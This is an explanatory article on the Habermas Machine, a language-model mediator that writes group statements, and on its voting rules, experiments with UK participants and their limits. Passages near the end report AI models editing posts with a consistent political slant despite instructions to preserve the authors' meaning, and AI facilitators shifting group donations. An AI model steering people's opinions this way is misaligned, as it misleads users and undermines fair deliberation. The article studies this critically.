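# The Habermas Machine: can AI mediation help people find common ground?

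## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A team at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine from large language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting text. The system reads the private opinions of a small group and writes a paragraph that the group is likely to endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 participants from the United Kingdom.

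The team had citizens' assemblies in mind. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who meet to discuss a public issue. France, Canada and Iceland have used large ones to help settle national policy. The members deliberate, meaning that they exchange reasons before they decide, whereas a referendum only counts votes. Deliberation is expensive and slow, and it works only in groups of limited size. Some people also talk more than others, and Tessler and colleagues note that some adopt extreme positions to pull the outcome their way, while others say what they think is acceptable. Some research has found that assemblies bring opinions closer together, and some that they drive them further apart.

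The DeepMind team borrowed a method from professional mediators called caucus mediation, in which the mediator hears each party privately and then proposes a text to all of them. Because the parties don't talk to each other, nobody can dominate the conversation. But they also never get to know each other, and they miss whatever a face or a tone of voice would have conveyed. The Habermas Machine acts as the mediator. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree.

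The Habermas Machine writes a one-paragraph group statement meant to express common ground. Common ground consists of propositions that members accept as a shared basis for further discussion, even if they do not fully believe them. A member who has not changed sides can still endorse a statement that sets out a disagreement fairly.

### A round of deliberation

One question in the experiments was "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Five people, each at a computer, first rate a position statement, a one-sentence claim for or against the change, which they rate again at the end of the session. Then each has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65. One member might write that people who can work and pay tax at 16 should have a say in how the government spends the money, and another that most 16-year-olds would vote as their parents do.

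The machine takes in the five members' opinions and returns several candidate statements within seconds. Each member rates how strongly they agree with each candidate and how good its argument is, then ranks the candidates. A voting rule combines the rankings, and the winning statement goes back to the group.

The members then criticise the winning statement, again in private. The member who worries about parental influence might complain that the statement mentions the worry but doesn't address it. The machine uses these critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write a new set of statements, which the members rate and rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised winner (most preferred the revised one) and answer a short survey on whether their views have changed.

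This process takes about 15 minutes, and a group covers three questions in roughly an hour. Participants know that an algorithm writes the statements. They never address each other, so they can learn about each other's reasons only from the machine's text.

### Two models and a simulated election

The machine contains two language models, both fine-tuned (trained further on examples of a particular task) from versions of Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. The larger has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and writes 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. The smaller, called the personalized reward model, has 1.4 billion parameters and uses one person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with a given candidate. The machine runs the smaller model for every member on every candidate, turns the results into a predicted ranking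 for each member, and counts those rankings as if they were ballots. It then outputs the winning statement.

The machine repeats the procedure to give members several statements to rank. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at four. Each has already beaten 15 others in an election with no human voters. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the machine infers what members want rather than asking them directly. Members' own rankings can then correct a bad prediction only among the four statements they see. If the reward model mispredicts someone's preferences, the draft that would have suited that person best may be one of the 60 that nobody in the group sees.

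The team trained both models on writing and ratings from 2,473 participants, who deliberated in 578 groups over 1,630 questions. These questions came from a pool of about 5,500, which the team made by writing 175 questions on British public affairs, having Chinchilla generate 10,000 similar ones, and vetting the results. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the supplementary materials to the *Science* paper, describes how the team trained the writing model in three iterations, with new participants each time. At each iteration the model learned only from those of its earlier statements that people had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality. This teaches it to write statements that groups tend to rate well, and the reward model then picks the one that suits the particular group.

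The reward model learned from rankings. When a member ranks four statements, that yields six comparisons of the form "this one over that one". To turn comparisons into scores the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that is now standard in training AI on human preferences. In a form equivalent to the one in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a textbook on such training, it reads:

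$$P(s \text{ preferred to } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,s) - r(x,t))}}$$

Here $x$ is the question together with one member's opinion, $s$ is the statement the member preferred, $t$ is the one they ranked lower, and $r$ is the score the reward model assigns. The fraction converts the difference in scores into a probability. Two statements with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 1 point, its chance rises to 73%, and if it leads by 3 points, to 95%. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The team also trained it to distinguish statements that people had rated as high quality from the rest.

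The formula uses only the differences between a member's scores, so adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rankings therefore show how a person orders the statements and, roughly, how firmly, but not whether one member's 5 means as much as another's. This matters if anyone wants to add different members' scores together.

### Counting the votes

The Habermas Machine combines members' rankings of the statements using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs. It uses the same rule for the simulated ballots and the real ones. For each pair of statements, the method counts how many members rank one above the other. A statement that wins all its pairings wins the election. Sometimes no statement does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then looks at chains of victories and takes each chain to be as strong as its narrowest victory.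 It picks a statement whose strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

One reason for this choice is that a language model repeats itself, so if it writes 16 statements on the voting age, several may be near-copies. The team stopped it from submitting exact duplicates but did nothing further to make the drafts diverse. When everyone votes for one favourite, near-copies can split their supporters' votes. For example, three members of a group of five might favour a cautious trial of votes at 16 while two favour no change, and the machine might write the trial proposal in three slightly different wordings. If each of the three supporters picks a different wording, no change wins with two votes, even though most of the group prefers a trial. Comparing statements in pairs avoids this, because each wording of the trial beats no change by 3 to 2,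 however many wordings there are. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones.

The guarantee covers only true clones, which are statements that every member ranks next to each other. Chooi and colleagues caution that merely similar statements can still shift the result. They also think the property can cause harm when it works as intended. Suppose the writing model produces 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If members see the neutral ones as interchangeable, the 99 count as one option, and a slim majority that prefers the insult can make it win.

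The deeper difficulty needs no clones. In the following example, which is purely illustrative, five members give three statements scores out of 7.

| Statement | Each of three members | Each of two members | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 4.0 | 2 |

The Schulze method uses only the order in which members rank the statements. Three members rank A above B and two rank B above A, so A beats B. A also beats C by 3 to 2 and becomes the group statement. Yet B has the highest average score and the highest minimum, since nobody scores it below 5. If B had been chosen instead of A, the majority would have lost one point each and the minority would have gained four each. A ranking doesn't show this, because scores of 7 and 6 produce the same order as scores of 7 and 1.

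Every ballot here had the same weight, but two of the five members still got the statement they liked least, so equal votes alone do not protect a minority. In practice the writing model reduces the problem, because it works from all five opinions and statements as lopsided as A may be rare. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions clearly influenced the statements, but that is an average over their groups, and the voting rule itself does not guarantee protection for any particular minority.

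So why not use the scores? The team's earlier system did. Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also generated 16 candidates and had a reward model score them for each member. They then combined the scores with a welfare function, a formula that turns many individual scores into one for the group. If $r_i(y)$ is member $i$'s predicted score for statement $y$ in a group of $n$, the main options were:

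$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} r_i(y) \qquad\quad \prod_{i} r_i(y) \qquad\quad \min_{i}\, r_i(y)$$

The average weights everyone's points equally, the product penalizes very low scores, and the minimum counts only the least satisfied member's score. All three would choose B in the example. On real data, Bakker and colleagues found no measurable difference between the welfare functions. A plausible reason is that 16 drafts from one fine-tuned model resemble each other, so the formulas usually pick the same one. The example shows what a rule allows, but the 2022 result suggests that real groups may not often end up in that position.

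Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the reasons for abandoning scores in a later paper from the DeepMind group, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They question the assumption that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's, an issue the Bradley-Terry formula leaves unresolved. They also worry about exaggeration. In the example, if two of the three majority members pretended to hate B and gave it 1 instead of 6, its average would drop to 3.6 and A would win. Members don't enter scores into the Habermas Machine, so they would have to exaggerate in their written opinions, which would work only if it changed the reward model's scores. Ranked ballots reduce the gain from exaggerating, since the worst anyone can do to a statement is rank it last.

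Chooi and colleagues propose a way around the apparent choice between rankings, which ignore intensity, and scores, which people can inflate. Their method uses only rankings and gives every coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size, an idea they take from the economist Hervé Moulin's work in the early 1980s. A coalition with 40% of the voters can block a statement if its members agree that more than 60% of the alternatives are better. A coalition with 60% of the voters needs to agree on more than 40%. The statements that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core.

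In the example, the two minority members, 40% of the group, both prefer B and C to A. Those are two of the three alternatives, or 67%, so the minority can block A. The three majority members can block C in the same way. B survives because the majority prefers only A to it, and 33% of the alternatives is too few for a veto. The averages also favoured B, but this rule selects it without comparing one person's points with another's. Chooi and colleagues suggest that the Habermas Machine could adopt this kind of rule without changing the rest of its design. That seems right, because the vote count is the easiest part of the system to replace.

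### Which parts matter

The team ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see how much worse it gets. Participants ranked statements from the full machine alongside statements from versions without the fine-tuning of the writer or without the simulated election. According to Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Bakker and colleagues had found the same thing in 2022, when their system clearly beat a fine-tuned model that lacked the final selection step. Writing a competent paragraph about five people's opinions appears to be easier than predicting which of 16 such paragraphs they will accept, which requires a model of each person.

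*habermas machine* recounts one session from such a comparison, in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The full machine's statement won the first vote. It mostly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government spend money on raising turnout by other means, which none of the five had mentioned. After the critiques, a statement from the version with no simulated election won, though by then the four candidates differed only in small details. The result in a single group can easily differ from the overall ablation result.

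The DeepMind team also tested whether a bigger, newer model could do the reward model's job without special training. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's most advanced models, the question and a member's opinion, and instructed it to rank candidate statements as that member would. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model, which had only 1.4 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues attributed the difference to training, since the reward model had learned the task from thousands of real rankings, while Gemini had only its instructions. The comparison covered only predicting rankings and did not test whether Gemini could write group statements as well as the Habermas Machine. It also dates from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since, so it is weak evidence about what a prompted model could do today.

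The nearest test with a newer model comes from Chooi and colleagues, who used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate voters but did not run the Habermas Machine. On topics such as abortion and policing, the model wrote one statement for each of 100 invented Americans, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. Various methods then chose or wrote a statement using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured how far each result fell short of the proportional veto core for the whole population, with 0 as the best score. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method 0.0108 and a random pick 0.0609.

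In the same test, gpt-5-mini could also write a new statement after reading the 20 statements and the rankings. It did better than the Schulze winner on abortion and policing and worse on the other four topics. A prompted model with no special training therefore did about as well as the Habermas Machine's voting rule, at least when the same model was playing the voters. When the researchers made every voter a conservative, the model's shortfall on abortion rose to 0.198 with the rankings and 0.231 without them. Both were worse than picking a statement at random (0.175), while the veto-based rule stayed at 0.0013. Chooi and colleagues had expected something like this, reasoning that developers train such models to suit the general population. When a group's views are far from that average, a model is a poor judge of what its members can agree on, and a voting rule works better.

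## What the experiments with UK participants showed

The DeepMind team ran seven experiments with the trained machine in 2023, all with adults living in the UK. They registered the sample sizes, the rules for excluding data and the main analyses in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The total of 5,734 participants includes everyone who helped to train the models, so each finding is based on far fewer people. The largest set of tests involved 1,692 people, and the comparison with human mediators involved 439.

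### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. These bonuses could raise their pay by up to about half. In each of four rounds, the other members wrote their opinions and then compared a statement by the machine with one by the mediator.

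Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's in 56% of choices. A statistical model of the choices put the machine's chance of being preferred at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%, so its lead is modest but unlikely to be luck. Later papers sometimes misreport the 56% figure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) says that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements, but the figure is a share of choices, and the same person could prefer the machine's statement on one question and the human's on the next.

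The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human mediators, and participants tended to rate longer statements higher. The team had tried in several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. When the team controlled for length, participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. The 56% figure is not adjusted for length.

How impressive the machine's result is depends on the human mediators it was compared with. They came from the same pool as the other participants, and Tessler and colleagues call them "nonprofessional". A professional mediator can ask people what they meant or test a proposal before making it, but these mediators only read some short paragraphs and wrote one of their own. The experiment had no critique phase, so it compared first drafts, and the machine's draft had already been selected through a simulated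 election.

A later trial suggests that novice mediators are easy to beat. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, with a language model playing the angry buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a novice human recruited online, and some had no mediator. Disputes ended in a walkout 58.0% of the time with a human mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 47.3% with the AI. Differences this large could easily arise by chance (P = 0.53). But the trial did not show that an untrained mediator is better than none, so the Habermas Machine's lead of 12 percentage points over novices is little evidence of how it would do against a professional.

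The DeepMind team also asked 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions to rate the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view, or was polarising.

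Tessler and colleagues describe this differently in the paper's abstract, where they write that participants rated the machine's statements "as more informative, clear, and unbiased". The word "unbiased" fits only one of the nine measures, the one about the writer's own opinion. A reader could easily take it to mean that the machine treated the two sides more fairly, but the raters found no such advantage. The evidence on the writer's own opinion is also weak. Its P value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference, was 0.028. Testing nine qualities gives nine chances of a fluke, and the usual strict correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. Only the result for clarity and informativeness (P = 0.001) meets it.

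### Revising after criticism

The three main cohorts, 1,692 people in 349 groups, went through the full procedure, including the critiques. In the final choice of each round, participants preferred the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time across the cohorts, and the preference held when length was controlled for.

One objection is that people may have judged the revised statement more favourably because they had put in more work by the time they saw it. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people value a thing more when they have worked for it, an effect called effort justification. Someone who has just spent several minutes criticising a paragraph may want to believe that the criticism improved it.

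So the team recruited another 245 people, in 50 groups, and had them all write critiques. Participants then rated and ranked new statements from the machine, some written using the critiques and others written without them. They saw both kinds at the same time and after the same effort, so effort justification would raise their opinion of both equally. The groups still ranked the statements informed by critiques higher, and this again held after controlling for length.

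This is the best controlled of the experiments, because the two kinds of statement differed in only one respect. It shows that the machine uses what people write in their critiques, but not why they like the result. A member may approve of a revision because it describes the whole group's position better, or because it now contains the sentence that member asked for.

### Changes of opinion

To find out whether people also changed their own views, the team took the ratings of the position statements from before and after the session and computed an index called group agreement. If $a$ members of a group of $n$ agree with the position statement, to whatever degree, and $d$ disagree, then:

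$$\text{group agreement} = 100 \times \frac{|a - d|}{n}$$

On the agreement index, a group of five scores 20 if it splits 3–2, 60 if it splits 4–1, and 100 if it is unanimous. The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, or about 8 on average.

In a group of five, one member who crosses from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points to the index, and one who moves from neutral to the larger side adds 20. The average gain of eight points is equivalent to one net switch between sides in every five group discussions, or one participant in 25. The average combines shifts in both directions. Where a group began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%.

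In the first cohort, the share of groups with every member on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This is mostly the cohort's 8.6-point change measured another way, although it looks more dramatic. If all the additional unanimous groups had started at 4–1, their lone dissenters switching sides would account for 6.3 of the 8.6 points.

Participants' own reports fit a modest effect. In 60.3% of rounds they reported no change of view, in 30.1% they said they had moved closer to the group's opinion, and in 4.6% they said they had moved some other way. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than the opinion they had written at the start. These answers are compatible, because the group statement was longer than the typical opinion and had been through a round of criticism, so a person might well find it a better expression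 of a view they already held.

The machine may not have caused the movement. People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, and the index can rise by chance. In a group split 3–2, which scores 20, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger raises the score to 60, while one person moving the other way reverses the split and leaves the score at 20. Reading four other people's reasons might also change minds without any mediator.

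The team therefore recruited 372 more people, in 75 groups, who wrote opinions and then read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement fell by half a point, a change indistinguishable from zero, and the difference from the groups that used the machine was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the main result reflects more than noise or exposure to other views.

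This result is weaker evidence about conversation. People in the control group read four separate paragraphs instead of a mediator's text, and they could not reply, ask questions or object. The paper's summary says convergence did not occur "when discussants directly exchanged views, unmediated", which suggests people talking to each other, but no experiment in the paper compared the machine with an ordinary discussion. The control group also skipped the critique phase, so its members spent less effort on each question than the people they were compared with.

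A result from the human-mediator experiment, which also had no critique phase, helps with that last problem. In the rounds where participants preferred the mediator's statement to the machine's, opinions converged to a similar extent. The explainer *habermas machine* also reports that the machine and the human mediators raised group agreement by about the same amount. Tessler and colleagues conclude that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself, whoever the mediator is. That seems the most natural reading, but the analysis was exploratory (the team had not committed to it in advance), and the participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement.

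If the benefits come from caucus mediation itself, the machine's main advantages are that it writes in seconds what took the human mediators several minutes and that it can do so for any number of groups at once.

The team also found that the more strongly a member endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the other members' initial ones. They take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground lets people shift their positions. It could equally be that open-minded people both endorse group statements and move towards the group. Endorsement was not randomly assigned, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Participants also gave their final ratings immediately after the session, so it is unknown whether the one person in 25 who switched sides still held the new position a month later.

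### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. To test the machine on a sample more representative of the public, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. The foundation selected 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Group agreement rose, much as it had in the main cohorts.

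Citizens' assemblies usually spend much of their time hearing from experts and gathering facts. This one went straight to deliberation, with roughly 20 minutes for each question, so participants could draw only on what they already knew and what they learned from one another through the machine.

Because every group answered the same questions, the team could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. The team found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions.

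| Position statement, in brief | Agreed before | Agreed after | P value for the shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | below 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | below 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | below 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | below 0.05 |

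Opposition to free childcare from birth grew from 33% to 41%, but the shift in ratings was not statistically significant. Views on Brexit did not change. On the other two questions, about the retirement age and the value of the internet, participants did not clearly move in the same direction.

These question-by-question results were exploratory, and with nine questions, one or two weak effects could appear by chance. The shifts on prisons and asylum are strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, while the other three are only suggestive. The assembly also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the machine caused the shifts. Spending five minutes writing out one's reasons might change an opinion on prisons even without a machine-written summary. The experiment in which 372 people read each other's opinions doesn't settle this, because it measured whether members of a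 group moved towards each other, not whether the whole sample moved in one direction. The team found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements predicted the shifts.

At a public talk, a political scientist asked about attitude change on polarised topics like Brexit. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Michael Henry Tessler replied that the shifts were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. The Brexit results support his answer. The asylum results are harder to reconcile with it, because asylum is also a contentious topic in British politics, yet an hour's session turned a minority position into a narrow majority. A shift of 12 points is small compared with the range of opinion in the country, but it would be enough to reverse many votes.

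### Replications and similar trials

The assembly is a replication by the same team. No independent group appears to have rerun the experiments with new participants, although DeepMind has published the questions and the data. Researchers who reuse the data have mostly had other aims. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) builds 6,020 prompt variants from the written opinions on 301 of the policy questions to test how robust language models are when they process such texts. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores how ambiguous the machine's statements are on eight topics, with about 70 statements for each. Ambiguity matters for endorsement because two people can agree with a vague sentence for opposite reasons. Neither project checks the 56% preference or the 8-point rise in agreement.

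The closest large trial comes from another team at Google DeepMind, and its main result was that neither of the two AI facilitators it tested significantly increased consensus. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put people in groups of three to divide a budget among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. Each group had five minutes of live text chat per round. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people in 225 groups, every group did one round with no facilitator, one with a language model that summarised the discussion, and one with a model that looked for problems such as agreement without reasons.

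This does not contradict the Habermas Machine results, because the task left little room for improvement. Groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went, and in the first round the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after talking. The facilitators also joined an open conversation, whereas the Habermas Machine keeps its participants apart. But the trial raises doubts about how much weight to give participants' approval. Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and often said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet the facilitators didn't make members' shares of the conversation more equal, and people wrote slightly fewer messages when a model was present.

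Parisi and colleagues also found that the facilitators changed where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received a share 5.5 percentage points lower with one facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the other than with no facilitator. Judging from the transcripts, the most likely cause is that the models kept restating the splits people had proposed, including unusual ones, which made them more prominent. This analysis was exploratory too. Still, it shows how a mediator can change a group's decision without changing the measured level of agreement. The index in the Habermas Machine experiments would also miss such an effect, because it measures only how much a group agrees, not which position it agrees on.

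*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used AI earlier in the process, to help people reflect on their views before they met as a group. Opinions shifted by an average of 0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with a static version of the exercise and 0.79 in the control condition, and the differences were not statistically significant. Deliberation therefore changed opinions without AI, which makes it more important to compare the Habermas Machine with a normal group discussion, as the DeepMind work did not.

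An AI mediator might be better than a novice at suggesting trade-offs. In Hale and Gratch's study, the AI suggested one, such as a refund in return for a withdrawn review, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers' messages also expressed less negative emotion after the AI intervened, as scored by another language model. The Habermas Machine made a similar suggestion in the session on compulsory voting, when it proposed spending on turnout instead.

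None of these trials compared an AI with professional mediators. A randomized experiment in Finland may at least separate the effects of different uses of AI in deliberation. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes the study, run in spring 2026, in which about 400 university students discuss the use of AI in higher education. Some groups use AI to learn about the topic, some to integrate their members' viewpoints, some for both and some for neither. The Habermas Machine also integrates viewpoints, and the groups without AI provide the comparison with unaided deliberation that the DeepMind experiments lack.

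## Whose views the statement carries: minorities, uniformity and manipulation

A rise in agreement is less welcome if the minority had no influence on what the group agreed on. Tessler and colleagues therefore measured how much the minority's opinions contributed to each group statement's position.

### Measuring the minority's share

The team first turned every opinion and group statement into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, using a language model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They did the same with two reference sentences for each question, one agreeing with the proposal and one disagreeing. The line between those two vectors is the position axis. Projecting a text onto the axis means finding the point on the line closest to the text's vector. If $v$ is that vector, and $v_{\text{yes}}$ and $v_{\text{no}}$ are the reference vectors, one way to write the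 position score is:

$$p(v) = \frac{(v - v_{\text{no}}) \cdot (v_{\text{yes}} - v_{\text{no}})}{\lVert v_{\text{yes}} - v_{\text{no}} \rVert^2}$$

The disagreeing sentence scores 0 and the agreeing one scores 1. The team then modelled the group statement's score $s$ as a weighted average of the members' scores $p_i$:

$$s = \sum_i w_i \, p_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The minority weight is the sum of the weights $w_i$ for the members on the smaller side. For example, suppose three members favour letting people vote at 16 and write opinions that score 0.8, while two oppose it and write opinions that score 0.2. A statement that scores 0.56 gives the opponents a weight of 0.4, their share of the group, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If the statement scored 0.68, their weight would be only 0.2. The team couldn't work out five weights from one statement, so it estimated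 them by regression across many groups with the same split, then averaged over the different splits.

Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, with a standard error of 0.03. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the critics' views. Members also preferred the revised statements, so the majority does not seem to have resented the change.

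The measure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The position scores of members' opinions correlated at 0.64 with the members' own ratings, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. The projection also discards the reasons a statement gives. A statement might score 0.56 because it explains the worry that teenagers will vote as their parents do, or because it recommends a cautious trial and never mentions the worry. The measure gives opponents the same weight in both versions, though they might feel represented by only one. Tessler and colleagues (2026) also call the measure imperfect, because common ground often comes from a new way of framing the issue that no mixture of the original opinions would produce.

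Chooi and colleagues point out that the weights are also averages. If half the groups gave their minorities no weight and half gave them double their share, the overall result would still look proportional.

### Why opinions still moved towards the majority

In the main cohorts, majorities still grew more often than minorities did. This can be true even if the revised statements gave minorities extra weight, because a statement can give a view more weight without persuading more people to hold it.

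With the same scores of 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, and a minority weight of 0.36, the statement scores 0.58. That is 0.22 from the majority's position and 0.38 from the minority's. Any minority weight below 0.5 leaves the statement closer to the majority. If everyone moved a quarter of the way towards it, the minority would move nearly twice as far as the majority, and its less certain members would be more likely to change sides. A statement can therefore give a minority more weight than its share of the group and still draw its members towards the majority.

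Counting the rounds in which each side grew may understate this pull toward the majority. In a group split 4–1, four people can leave the majority but only one can leave the minority, so if everyone were equally likely to switch, majorities would shrink more often than they grew. Instead, they grew more often than they shrank. This suggests that minority members were individually more likely to switch, although neutral members who took a side complicate the calculation.

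Whether this is a problem depends on why they moved. A dissenter may have learned something, since four people can usually offer more arguments than one, or may have noticed that they were outnumbered. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they read leaned that way, and found no significant relationship (b = 0.058, SE = 0.07, P = 0.37). They conclude that the content of the statements moved people, rather than exposure to the majority's view. The test is too imprecise to establish that, and even a balanced statement can reveal which side is larger. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is somewhat reassuring, though people don't always notice such pressure.

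### Bland statements, narrower views and a common drift

According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, the Habermas Machine turns deliberation into optimizing statements for agreement, and its smooth paragraphs remove the disagreements and emotional responses that help people understand each other's values. This worry about homogenization covers three things: a statement may be bland, the members of a group may come to think alike, or many separate groups may shift their views in the same direction.

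Outside raters in the UK experiments found the machine's statements more informative than those of the human mediators, so the statements were not obviously bland. But language models tend to smooth over conflict. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied summaries of film reviews, where critics openly disagreed about some aspect of roughly 40% of the films. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled the disagreement reasonably well when they weighed the reviews and wrote the summary in one step, but smaller models often did not. Results were steadier when a formal procedure first worked out the collective verdict on each aspect, such as the plot or the acting, and the language model only put it into words.

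The Habermas Machine writes candidate statements first and applies a voting rule afterwards. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) criticises this because a fair vote can't make up for an unfair set of candidates. If all 16 drafts omit the worry about parental influence, no voting rule can choose one that includes it. The paper proposes building fairness into the writing, as the model picks each fragment of text. One version aims for the statement that is best for the least satisfied member. The Habermas Machine's critique phase partly remedies the problem, but only if a member points out the omission and the next drafts correct it.

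Members' views narrowed only modestly, as measured by the group agreement index. The index measures only which side people are on, so members on the same side may still have quite different reasons. It can't detect a fall in the variety of reasons, which would be more worrying because later discussions need those reasons.

Drift across groups matters most for a system that many groups use at once. One model working with 75 groups may repeat the same slant in all of them, whereas any slants among 75 human mediators would partly cancel out.

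In the virtual citizens' assembly, opinion moved in a common direction on several questions, and the team tested whether bias in the AI's statements explained the shifts. For each group and question, they calculated the share of statements on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion and tested whether it predicted the proportion of members who moved to that side. The slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, P = 0.152). The paper's summary concludes that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

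A slope of 0.11 means that going from no statements on the "agree" side to all of them was associated with 11 percentage points more members moving towards agreement. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to 25 points. People therefore probably didn't simply adopt whichever side the text favoured, which would give a slope near 100 points, but a moderate effect is still possible. At the top of the interval, going from evenly balanced statements to entirely one-sided ones would move about 12% of members, as large as the assembly's shift on asylum. With this standard error, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the slope was about 20 points or more.

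There are two further reasons for caution. Errors in the position scores tend to pull an estimated slope towards zero. The test also depends on differences between statements, so it is poorly suited to detecting a slant that is the same for every group, which is the kind one would expect from a single model.

Evidence from another setting suggests that such slants are common. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics. They told the models to preserve each author's meaning, but the edits still leaned in particular directions, such as for gun control and against atheism. The slants were largely similar across models, perhaps because developers train them on much the same internet text. A model's stated opinion was a poor guide to the slant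 of its edits, with a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed favourable views but edited posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how small slants can accumulate. Each person's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a mixture of their starting view and the edited views they see from others. The model's edits pull each expressed view $x$ towards a fixed point $\nu$:

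$$f(x) = m x + (1 - m)\nu$$

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their starting view a weight of 0.2, while the edits have $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.8$. The first edit moves a view of 0.5 to only 0.53. But as people respond to the edited views and the model edits their responses, the population settles at about 0.59, nearly three times as far from 0.5. A one-hour session with the Habermas Machine has too few rounds for much of this drift to build up, but repeated use by the same public might allow it.

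### From five people to a thousand

The finding that minorities received proportionate weight comes from groups of about five people. A summary of a thousand opinions could much more easily leave someone out.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and 4,500 human judgements of AI-written summaries. The researchers used the judgements to train a scoring model, which then rated how well summaries by 18 language models represented each opinion. They also collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

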